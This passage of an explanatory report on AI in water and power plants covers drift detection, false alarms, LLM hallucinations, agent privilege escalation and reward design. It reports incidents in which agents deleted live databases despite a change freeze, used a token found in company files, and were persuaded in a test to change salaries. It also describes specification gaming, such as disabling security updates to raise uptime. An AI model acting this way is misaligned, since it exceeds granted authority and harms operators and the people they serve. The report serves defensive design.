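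The sharp fall in R² for flow is partly due to how R² is calculated. The error barely changed between the first two tests, and R² fell mainly because the flow varied much less in the later records, so their average was already a good guess. The conductivity results are stronger evidence of a real decline, since the error more than tripled by the spring of 2024. However, that last test used only 46 conductivity readings, and the plant's records lacked consistent data on feed-water chemistry and membrane age. Es Sellami and colleagues therefore could not establish whether the water, the membranes, the settings or the sensors had changed.

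*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result with more data. The study used about seven months of records, covering 2,283 two-hour cycles, from a Chinese steelworks plant that bakes iron ore into lumps for the blast furnace. The models predicted the chemical composition of the lumps. An LSTM (a common neural network for time series) had an average error of 1.44% when the cycles were shuffled and 4.23% when they were in their true order. All six models did worse in time order, although the error of the researchers' own model, which keeps updating itself, rose only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

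An operator who buys a model should ask how the vendor split the data into training and test sets, because an accuracy figure from a random split measures how well the model fills gaps in past data.

### Detecting drift

Researchers distinguish two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, written P(X) in *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting*. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between those inputs and the outcome the model predicts, written P(Y|X). Either can be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). For example, the opening of a bottling plant is an abrupt change, and summer demand recurs every year.

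One common way to watch the inputs is the population stability index (PSI). An engineer divides an input's values into bands and compares the share of days in each band during training, t, with the recent share, r:

PSI = Σ (r − t) × ln(r ÷ t)

The sum runs over all the bands. The PSI is zero if the shares match, and by a common rule of thumb a value above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

Suppose that total daily demand at the pumping station was below 4,500 cubic metres on 30% of the training days, between 4,500 and 5,000 on 50%, and above 5,000 on 20%. A week after the bottling plant opens, the shares for the last 20 days are 20%, 35% and 45%. The three bands add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20 to the PSI, which comes to about 0.30, so the utility should investigate.

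The example also shows how crude the PSI is. Days with demand of 5,100 and 6,300 fall into the same band, so the PSI took a week to show a change that a check against the training maximum would have caught on the first day. With only 20 days of data, the PSI would average about 0.1 by chance even if nothing had changed.

The PSI can miss concept drift entirely. For example, a new household electricity tariff might lead people to run their washing machines in the evening instead of the afternoon. Total daily demand, the temperature and the days of the week stay the same, so the PSI of every input stays low, but the model's evening forecasts are now too low.

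A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can find this because it watches the errors. Each day, the engineer takes the error e, here the actual evening demand minus the forecast, subtracts an allowance k for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + e − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. If the evening errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 70 cubic metres, a typical choice is k = 35 and h = 280. The first six evenings after the tariff change might look like this:

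| Evening | Error e (m³) | Running sum S (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 120 | 145 |
| 4 | 70 | 180 |
| 5 | 100 | 245 |
| 6 | 90 | 300 |

None of these errors is unusual by itself, but the chart raises an alarm on the sixth evening. A second chart with the signs reversed would catch forecasts that are too high.

With these settings, a one-sided chart gives a false alarm roughly every eleven months if the errors are independent from day to day. Real errors often persist from one day to the next, and Nikseresht shows that a detector that ignores this persistence raises alarms for changes that never happened. Correcting for it makes detection slower. In one of Nikseresht's examples, a detector that allows one false alarm in five years takes about 16 days to detect a moderate shift if the errors are independent, and 67 days if they are fairly persistent.

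Nikseresht ran the detector on PJM's historical data, where it raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 for a drop in demand that it dated to 9 March, about four weeks earlier. It estimated the drop at 3.89 gigawatts, about 4% of the grid's average load. The alarm did little to improve the forecasts' accuracy, because the forecasting model already corrected itself using its errors from the previous two weeks. The alarm was mainly useful for showing operators that demand had shifted, and by how much.

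A grid operator learns the actual load within hours, but many plants wait much longer for the true outcome. The steelworks needs a laboratory to analyse each sample before it can update its chart of errors. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) adds that errors may rise only some time after the underlying change, and that an error figure gives little indication of the cause.

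False alarms are especially hard to confirm in predictive maintenance. CISA gives the example of a model that should detect generator failures 30 days in advance. The operator can't count an alarm as false until 30 days have passed without a failure. If the operator replaces the suspect part straight away, nobody may ever find out whether the alarm was right.

When outcomes arrive late, only the inputs can give an early warning. Zhao and colleagues compare recent inputs with the training data across all variables at once, and update the model before the laboratory results arrive. But a change in inputs may be harmless. A utility that investigated every high PSI would investigate most heatwaves, but would not notice the washing machines until the evening figures came in.

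### Why most alarms can be false

A model that is accurate and free of drift can still produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a model checks every pump once a day for signs of an approaching fault, and a fault is approaching in one check out of 1,000. The model catches 95% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other checks.

Of 100,000 pump-days, 100 precede a fault, and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the remaining 99,900, which is 1,998 false alarms. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real, because so few pump-days precede a fault. Statisticians call this underlying frequency of faults the base rate.

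For a utility with 50 pumps, that means one false alarm a day and one true alarm about every three weeks. If a technician needs half an hour to check each alarm, the false ones take up about 180 hours a year. Some false alarms will also lead the utility to stop a healthy pump.

An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 95% of the time, so ignoring alarms soon becomes a sensible habit. It is also dangerous, because true alarms look the same as false ones. CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes. It gives no measurements, but the high proportion of false alarms is enough to make the warning credible. CISA also advises operators to compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of true ones, a comparison that the phrase "catches 95% of faults" omits.

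Even a model that caught every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%, and the model would probably miss more faults as a result.

A second check is often more practical. If a technician follows up each alarm with an independent test that has the same error rates, about 69% of the pumps flagged by both will have a fault, and the two steps together still catch 90% of faults. The second test has to be independent because another model running on the same vibration sensor would repeat any error that comes from the sensor.

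Drift increases the burden of false alarms. If pump wear raises the model's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, operators receive twice as many. Drift detectors also have a base-rate problem. A company that runs 50 models, each with a one-sided CUSUM chart like the one above, should expect about one false drift alarm a week.

### Whether retraining solves the problem

Gao and colleagues found that retraining a model on recent data works against drift if it happens often enough. They compared retraining after every 5 batches, or about every ten days, with retraining after every 100 batches, or roughly twice a year. In one comparison, frequent retraining removed about 80% of the out-of-range predictions, while infrequent retraining made only a marginal difference. The gains were smaller in their broader benchmark, where retraining every 5 batches cut the number of very poor predictions by 25 to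 30% after the supplier's move and by 10 to 15% under gradual drift. In some tests with a fixed window of training data, retraining every 100 batches was worse than not retraining at all.

Results were less encouraging at the drinking-water plant, where retraining on newer data did not make the model dependable from one season to the next. Es Sellami and colleagues retrained their random forest on all earlier data before each of four successive periods in 2023. The conductivity errors for those periods were 72, 195, 115 and 74, in order.

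Retraining can't restore information that a faulty sensor no longer provides. *Staying Alive* (2025) describes a refinery test case in which a flow sensor drifted and full retraining reduced the model's mean squared error only from 0.200 to 0.169. Recalibrating or replacing the sensor would be the better repair.

Frequent updates also carry risks. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* warns that continuous retraining can make a model lose what it learned earlier, incorporate erroneous sensor readings, or gradually move away from the conditions in which engineers validated it. In chlorine monitoring, for example, software that mistakes slow contamination for sensor drift and adapts to it may come to treat polluted water as normal.

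An unusual period can degrade a model in a similar way. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that rapid updates can be unstable during extreme events, when informative data are scarce and outcomes may arrive late. Such conditions can also be short-lived. In the PJM data, Nikseresht's detector dated the recovery in demand to 2 June 2020, less than three months after the drop, so a model that had fully adapted to the lockdown would soon have been wrong again.

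A retrained model is a new model, so the tests that established the old one's region of validity don't automatically apply to it. A plant that retrains every ten days can't repeat months of testing, but it can run a shorter automatic test on recent data and some known difficult cases, keep the previous version ready, and switch back if the new one does worse. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The pumping station, for example, could return to a fixed level of 4.0 metres whenever an input lies outside the training range. This would preserve the tank's reserve but temporarily raise the electricity bill.

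Correcting the output is a more cautious alternative. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) concerns soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity the plant can measure only occasionally. After maintenance or a change in raw material, new laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. In the meantime, a system named ROAM uses an LLM to interpret shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, and adjusts the estimate within a fixed limit. If the records are unclear or the signals conflict, it reduces the correction or returns to the original estimate. The validated model stays in place, so the correction is easy to reverse. The method has not yet had long trials in closed-loop production.

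### Invented answers from language models

Plant staff may also ask an LLM questions directly. Suppose an operator asks at what bearing temperature pump 3 should be shut down, and the LLM has no access to that pump's manual. It may still answer "85 °C", in the same tone as a correct answer. Such hallucinations resemble forecasts made outside the training data. An LLM builds its reply from likely sequences of words, and a plausible temperature is a likely reply whether or not anyone has written down the real limit. CISA lists unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts among the possible results of giving decision-makers false information.

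Hallucinations are harder to guard against than bad forecasts, partly because they can occur on the first day of use, without any change in the plant. Engineers can describe a demand model's region of validity in numbers, such as daily totals up to 5,500 cubic metres, but they can't easily do the same for questions in everyday language. An LLM might answer correctly about pump 3 and give a made-up figure for pump 8, even though the two questions differ by one character. A PSI calculated on the topics of the questions would show nothing unusual, and someone would have to look up the right answers to chart the errors.

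It helps to give the LLM the plant's manuals and have it show the operator the passage behind each answer, but the LLM may still pick the manual for a different model of pump. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is wrong. A handheld thermometer would confirm the bearing's current temperature but not the limit, so the operator would still have to open the manual. ROAM's fixed limit also contains the damage if its LLM misreads a maintenance log, but an operator who acts on an invented shutdown temperature has no such protection.

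## Agents that gain or use more access than their task needs

If an LLM invents a shutdown temperature for a pump, a human operator can still check the manual before acting on it. An AI agent with access to the pump's controls might act on the figure before anyone checks it. The harm an agent's mistakes can do therefore depends heavily on its privileges, meaning its permissions to read, change or run things in a computer system. Security specialists call it privilege escalation when a program gains permissions, or the practical use of them, beyond those its owner granted for the task.

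### How an agent gets its permissions

Suppose the water utility buys an LLM-based agent to plan maintenance at the pumping station, alongside the software that already proposes tank levels. The agent's job is to read the plant's history and open a maintenance order when a pump needs attention. Before it can do either, the IT staff have to set up four things:

- An identity is the name under which other systems recognise the agent, such as "maintenance-agent".
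- A credential proves that identity. It may be a password, a cryptographic key or a token, which is a long string of characters that software sends with each request.
- A role is a bundle of permissions, such as "maintenance planner", that staff attach to the identity.
- A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that queries the historian or one that fills in an order form.

To look up a pump's vibration, the LLM writes a short text naming the query tool and the readings it needs. Ordinary software around the LLM turns this text into a request, adds the credential and sends it to the historian. The historian checks that the credential is genuine (authentication) and that the role allows the query (authorisation), then returns the data.

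Neither check covers the reason for the request. The historian can't determine whether a planner asked for the data, a sentence in some document prompted the agent to fetch them, or the LLM misinterpreted its task. Other systems don't receive the agent's instructions either, so if the utility writes "never open orders for the tank" in the prompt but the agent's role allows such orders, the order system will accept one.

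The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They also advise organisations to keep a registry of approved agents and to refuse any agent or key not in it. An agent that runs under an employee's account can do everything the employee can, which is usually far more than one task requires.

### How access outgrows the task

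The simplest way for an agent to end up with more access than it needs is to be given it at the start. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Granting broad access is tempting because a missing permission stops the agent with an error right away, while an unneeded one causes no visible trouble until something goes wrong.

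An agent's access can also grow after it enters service, which is one form of scope creep. A common cause is a change to a role the agent holds. Suppose the pumping station's human planners start covering the night shift, and the IT staff add "silence alarms" to the maintenance planner role. The agent has the same role, so it can now silence alarms too, although nobody considered whether it should.

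Some systems check permissions once and store the result to save time. In the agencies' customer-support scenario, a company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored approvals, it can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The agent is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too.

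Stored approvals also cause problems when there is no attacker. For example, the order system might check the maintenance agent's role only when the system starts. If the utility later withdraws that role because the agent has been opening strange orders, the agent can keep opening them until someone restarts the system.

Sharing credentials also gives agents more access than they need. If five agents each need four different permissions and the utility gives them one shared key, that key must grant all twenty. Each agent then has five times the access it needs, anyone who steals the key gets the same access, and cancelling it stops all five agents. The agencies warn that keys are easiest to steal when organisations share them, never change them or protect them poorly.

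Access can also pass between agents that trust each other. In the procurement scenario, where an attacker took over a purchasing agent through a minor tool, other agents had gradually come to rely on that agent's output. If a payment agent pays every invoice that the purchasing agent approves, anyone who controls the purchasing agent can in practice make payments, even though neither agent has been given new permissions.

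### The confused deputy

The agencies describe the procurement attack as a "confused deputy", a name that comes from a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its shared computers. Norm Hardy (1988) recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, calling his story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. It involved a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run.

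Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

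Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer's for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and a list of all the protected files would have needed updating whenever a new one appeared. Blocking the whole directory wasn't an option either, because some customers might have had legitimate access to files there. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

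Hardy instead preferred a design based on capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses a separate capability for the statistics. A customer without access to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, so the mix-up can't happen.

The problem is harder to solve with LLMs. Tymshare's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions. An LLM receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text, and may treat a sentence from any of them as an instruction. The software around the LLM therefore has to track whose authority applies to each action.

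*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes an internal test in which the business software company's security team persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. Cross attributes this to a gap in permissions rather than a failure of the model. That seems right, although a better model might also have refused. The salary system accepted the change only because the agent had some way to write to it. If the system had checked the permissions of the person making the request, as Hardy's design would require, the change would have failed.

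### Incidents on live systems

"Privilege escalation" can refer to three different failures. An organisation may give an agent too much access, someone else may use the agent's access, or the agent itself may find and use access that nobody meant it to have. The ServiceNow test is an example of the second. The best-known incidents that involved no outsider come from cloud computing and software development, where agents are common.

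The most disputed incident affected Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent resolve a problem without intervening, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, as CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that their changes did not need a second person's review.

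Amazon rejects this account. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also denies a second outage the newspaper reported. Since the interruption, Amazon has required peer review for access to live systems.

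The two accounts agree on the main point, that someone or something had too much access. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but its explanation does not show that the agent was irrelevant. An engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a fault, and Amazon has not said publicly whether Kiro made that choice. The new review rule would help in either case, because a second person could catch a bad decision before it affects the live system.

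An instruction not to change a system offers little protection if the agent still has permission to change it. In an earlier case, reported by Fortune (2025), an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent evidently still had permission to make them.

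In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, gained extra access on its own. The company was using the Cursor coding tool with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It had no token for the deletion, so it used one it found elsewhere in the company's files, and the deletion destroyed the live database.

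PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes its founder, Jer Crane, as saying that Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete live data. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent got the same response as any automated script with that token. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS got its data back.

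The PocketOS case involved two of the failures, because the agent looked for a credential and the credential gave far too much access. Such searches are common enough that NIST and its partners tell developers to expect advanced agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Organisations therefore can't rely on an agent overlooking a password in a file.

Identifying which failure occurred is important because each needs a different fix. A narrower role would have limited the damage at AWS. Tying each action to the rights of the person who requested it would have stopped the salary changes. If an agent searches for credentials, the organisation has to keep them out of its reach. Infrastructure operators already have reason to do this. CISA (2025) searched one operator's network for intruders and found none, but its top recommendation was to avoid storing passwords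 or credentials in plain text.

Nobody knows how often such incidents happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells AI security products, and the count can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many agents are in use. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval. These figures cover organisations in general, and none of the incidents above involved industrial equipment, so the evidence is stronger on how agents behave with broad access than on how often water or power companies grant it.

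### Permissions on paper and in effect

At the pumping station, the maintenance agent can read the historian and open maintenance orders, but it has no access to the PLC that runs the pumps. An older scheduling program, which has permission to change setpoints, reads new orders every night and prepares the plant for the work. When an order concerns the tank's inlet valve, the program lowers the level setpoint so that the water stands at 2.3 metres when the technicians arrive. The utility wrote the program when only human planners could open orders, and they knew not to book such work for a summer evening.

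| On paper | In effect |
|---|---|
| The agent may read the historian | It can see the tank's level, the town's demand and the pumps' running hours |
| The agent may open maintenance orders | It can choose when the scheduling program lowers the tank |
| The agent may not change setpoints | It can change the setpoint from 4.0 to 2.3 metres by ordering work on the inlet valve |
| The agent may not stop the pumps | It can cause the PLC to stop them until the level has fallen to 2.3 metres |

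Suppose the agent finds that the inlet valve is overdue for inspection and books the work for 17:00 on a Thursday, when a technician is free. The scheduling program lowers the water level in the tank to 2.3 metres by then. If demand is again 400 cubic metres an hour that evening, the level falls by 0.25 metres an hour and reaches 2.0 metres at 18:12, when the low-level trip cuts off the supply. If the level had started at the usual 4.0 metres, it would still have been 3.25 metres at 20:00.

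Every check worked. The agent was allowed to open the order, and the PLC accepted a command from a program allowed to send it. The scheduling program was a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to make a change that the agent had no right to make. There was no attacker, and the agent didn't look for extra access. It may have had no information about what the scheduling program would do.

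Reviewing accounts one at a time would miss this, because the agent's account has no permission for the PLC. The utility can find the route by drawing a diagram of its systems, with an arrow from each system to any other that acts on its output. Here the arrows lead from the agent to the order system, then to the scheduling program, then to the PLC. The agent's effective permissions may extend to everything it can reach along the arrows.

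The diagram shows where to look, but reviewers may overestimate the danger unless they note what each step allows. This agent can choose when the level changes but not the new level, because the scheduling program always sets it to 2.3 metres. If the order form had a box for the desired level, the agent could request 1.5 metres instead.

The example also shows a weakness in otherwise good advice from CISA, which encourages designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no lasting access back into the plant's network. The utility could follow this advice fully by giving the agent a copy of the historian, and even protect the connection with a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The agent's orders would still reach the plant through the scheduling program, so the utility has to trace where an agent's output goes as well as where its data come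 from.

Based on Hardy's remedy, the scheduling program could change the setpoint only if the person or agent that opened the order has the right to do so. An order from the agent would then schedule the inspection but would not change the water level until a planner approved it. The approval screen would need to show the planned level, because the planner could not tell from "inspect inlet valve, Thursday 17:00" that the town's reserve is about to shrink.

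### Least privilege, short-lived credentials and repeated checks

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to specify the exact resources, operations and period that access covers. The maintenance agent, for example, could be allowed to read vibration and running hours for the station's pumps and create draft orders for those pumps, but not to create orders for the tank or delete anything. A permission to "use the maintenance system" would be much easier to set up, but it would also allow tank orders and deletions.

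The agencies also suggest splitting work between agents, such as a "Reader" that can only gather information and an "Actuator" that can only carry out approved actions. The split helps only if the Actuator checks the Reader's suggestions, because an Actuator that carries out all of them would recreate the problem at the pumping station.

Credentials that expire when a job ends reduce the time in which anyone can misuse them. If the maintenance agent needs access for ten minutes a day, a permanent token is usable for 144 times as long as necessary. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token the PocketOS agent found was long-lived. If it had expired after its last legitimate use, the agent's request would have failed. Expiry does not prevent mistakes made while the agent still has access.

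The agencies recommend replacing stored approvals with a central service that decides on each request as it arrives, using the agent's current identity and permissions. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing access to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. But every action then depends on the central service, so if it fails, the organisation must either stop its agents or let them act unchecked. For most office tasks, stopping them is the better choice.

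Limiting an agent's network connections can prevent misuse of access when the other measures fail. NIST advises developers to allow connections only to approved destinations where possible. An agent that finds a powerful token can't use it if the network blocks connections to the system that accepts the token.

The agencies want a person to approve each action that could be damaging or hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or resetting a system. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. None of these measures ensures that an agent uses its remaining access well, since it can cause harm within narrow permissions.

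### Equipment that cannot check who is asking

These measures work only if the system receiving a request can identify the sender, and equipment in a plant often can't. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, states that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. An old PLC has no user accounts and will execute a correctly formed command from any device that can reach it. A utility's policy can limit an agent to read-only access, but the PLC can't enforce that limit.

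Secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for more than two decades, according to other CISA guidance from February 2026 quoted by MeriTalk. Operators have been slow to adopt them because of the cost and fear of interruptions. Equipment stays in service for decades, and a utility can't easily take a pumping station offline to replace a controller that still works. Even where newer equipment supports secure communication, operators often turn that feature off so the equipment will work with older devices.

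Operators can put access checks in front of old equipment rather than in it. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a specially protected computer through which every remote user must log in. A privileged access management system can then enforce read-only access, record what users do and allow changes only for a limited time. Many operators already set such time limits for maintenance contractors and could apply them to agents.

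Another option is a gateway that checks messages before they enter the old part of the network. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that this protects communications only up to the gateway. At the pumping station, a gateway could confirm that a new setpoint came from the scheduling program. It could not stop another device on the PLC's side from sending one, or detect that the scheduling program was acting on an agent's order.

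Operators on a shift often share one login to avoid delays. CISA accepts this in some plants and suggests storing the password in a digital vault that can change it regularly. An agent should not use the shared account, because it would have all the operators' access rights and the equipment would treat its commands as theirs.

Strict controls can also endanger the process they are meant to protect. Suppose the server that issues short-lived credentials fails when the tank is at 2.3 metres and falling by 0.25 metres an hour. The operator has 72 minutes to get back into the controls before the trip cuts off the town. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests closely audited, short-lived "break-glass" accounts that work when the normal login fails. These accounts are among the most powerful in the plant, so the utility has to keep their passwords where staff can get them quickly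 but agents can't.

For the same reason, CISA generally considers digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, safer than full encryption for protecting plants' messages. If a certificate expires, equipment can still read signed, unencrypted messages, so the pumps can keep running.

Some newer controllers can set read and write permissions for individual data points, so a utility could let a program read the tank level and change the setpoint but nothing else. CISA also advises against directly linking the login systems of the office and the plant. This advice is useful for AI agents because most of them run on the business network, where an overly broad role is easy to acquire. With separate logins, a mistake in the office directory would not give an agent access to the pumps. The scheduling program would still need its own check, since it accepts commands from the office and is authorized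 to change the setpoint.

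## Agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways

An agent with only the access its task needs can still do harm, because it may use that access to reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because installing them requires rebooting. The agent may well have permission to manage updates, and uptime does improve. But the organisation wanted a dependable system, and a system without security updates becomes easier to attack over time.

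### How permitted actions cause harm

The uptime agent is a case of specification gaming, because it meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. The same could happen at the pumping station. Suppose the utility asks its maintenance agent to reduce the number of low-level warnings, and lets it adjust the warning threshold because ageing sensors sometimes require this. The agent moves the threshold from 2.5 metres to 2.1. Warnings become rarer, but when the level is falling by 0.25 metres an hour, operators get 24 minutes' warning before the trip cuts off the town, instead of two hours'.

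Over-optimisation means taking a reasonable goal to an extreme because nobody has enforced a boundary. Software that minimises the electricity bill might let the tank fall to 2.05 metres every evening. That level is inside the operating envelope but leaves only 20 cubic metres of usable water. If demand rose to 400 cubic metres an hour, that reserve would last 12 minutes even with the pumps at full power.

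Agents can also misread an instruction. An operator who writes "get the tank ready for Thursday" may want it full because hot weather is forecast. An agent that finds a tank inspection on Thursday's calendar may lower the level instead.

The agencies also warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a serious one. For example, a vibration sensor on pump 3 might go offline for an hour. One of the agent's tools fills the missing readings with zeros, another flags zero vibration as a seized motor, and the agent opens an urgent order to take the pump out of service. The station loses a healthy pump even though each tool works as designed.

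The agencies recommend clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. These rules are worth writing, but each blocks only a shortcut that somebody has thought of. If the utility forbids changes to the warning threshold, the agent could still reduce warnings by having the sensor report less often.

### Limits written as a penalty

Developers train some controllers with reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical score called a reward. Training then adjusts the software toward actions that score higher. The developers have to express everything they want as numbers, including the limits on what the controller may do.

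Suppose the utility trains a pumping agent this way and authorises it to write setpoints. The agent minimises this daily cost, where p is a penalty in dollars per metre:

cost = electricity + p × max(0, 2.0 − lowest level)

On a day when power is expensive, letting the level fall 0.5 metres below the limit saves $40. Whether the agent does so depends entirely on p:

| Penalty per metre | Penalty for 0.5 metres | Saving | Net gain from the breach |
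|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $40 | $15 |
| $80 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $100 | $50 | $40 | −$10 |

With a penalty of $50 a metre, the breach is the correct solution to the problem the developers set. It becomes unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $80 a metre. If the simulation left out the low-level trip, training would not reveal the mistake. At the real station, an agent aiming for 1.5 metres would trigger the trip at 2.0 metres and cut off the town.

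The $80 threshold holds only if the electricity price stays the same and each centimetre of the breach saves the same amount. If the price doubles, the same breach saves $80 and the penalty has to exceed $160 a metre. If the first 10 centimetres saved $15, a penalty of $100 a metre would prevent the half-metre breach but still leave a profit of $5 on a 10-centimetre one. The penalty therefore has to exceed the highest saving per metre at any depth, at the highest electricity price the station will face.

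Developers like such penalties because they make training easier. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), the software controlling a simulated heating and cooling system receives a penalty that grows with each degree below 20 °C or above 26 °C, so any move toward the permitted range improves its score. A fixed penalty for leaving the range would not give the software this guidance.

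A reward can also omit something important. The controller in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) ran a simulated building for $37.18 a day with no comfort violations. But its reward excludes temperature whenever the building is unoccupied, so the controller would have received no penalty for letting the building get cold enough overnight to freeze the pipes.

Designers often set the size of a penalty by trial and error. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen that way. To test how much the weight matters, they simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and ran three kinds of controller, each under twelve penalty weights. Two learned by reinforcement, and one planned ahead with a model of the building. Each had to save energy while keeping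 the temperature within limits.

With the same penalty formulation, the three controllers made very similar trade-offs between energy and comfort, although at somewhat different weights. At the largest of the twelve weights, their energy use differed by at most 2%, whereas switching from a penalty to a hard limit changed it by 7 to 33%. Operators who ask vendors which algorithm a controller uses should therefore also ask how its developers expressed the limits. The study covers one simulated house, so the percentages won't apply to a waterworks.

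### Hard constraints and their costs

Under a hard constraint, the pumping agent would choose the cheapest plan that keeps the level at or above 2.0 metres, and it could not accept a lower level for any saving, however large.

This costs money even on ordinary days. In the Brussels simulations, the hard versions broke the temperature limits less than the largest ordinary penalty did, but used more energy. As the penalty weight increased, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour outside the limits grew about a hundredfold, which helps explain why a developer might settle for a smaller penalty.

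A hard constraint causes a different problem when no available action can satisfy it. Suppose the tank stands at 2.05 metres and demand jumps to 400 cubic metres an hour. The pumps deliver 300 at most, so the level will reach the 2.0-metre limit within 12 minutes whatever the agent does. Software that searches only for plans within the limit finds none and may return an error. If the station then keeps following the last valid command and runs the pumps at half power, the level falls by 0.625 metres an hour instead of 0.25 and reaches the limit in under five minutes.

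The developers therefore have to decide in advance what the agent should do when it can't comply. One solution is a very large penalty for breaking the limits. Above a certain threshold, the penalty gives the same plan as a hard constraint whenever a permitted plan exists. When none exists, it leads the agent toward the smallest possible breach, which here means running the pumps at full power. Liebeskind and colleagues had to use large weights because their house had no cooling and sometimes started outside the temperature limits. At the pumping station, the agent should also alert an operator, who can ask large customers to use less water.

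Limits described as "hard" can still be broken. The reinforcement learners in the Brussels study enforced the limits only on average over many simulated days, so they could break a limit in one hour and still meet it on average. A controller that plans with a model keeps within the limits only if the model and its forecasts are accurate. If the demand forecast is 60 cubic metres an hour too low, the water in the tank can fall below 2.0 metres even if the plan never lets it.

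Developers can also remove a limit from the reward and enforce it outside the agent. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes building controls that guarantee minimum ventilation this way, whatever the agent has learned. The agent then has one fewer objective to trade off against energy use.

### Tests on simulated grids and a real plant

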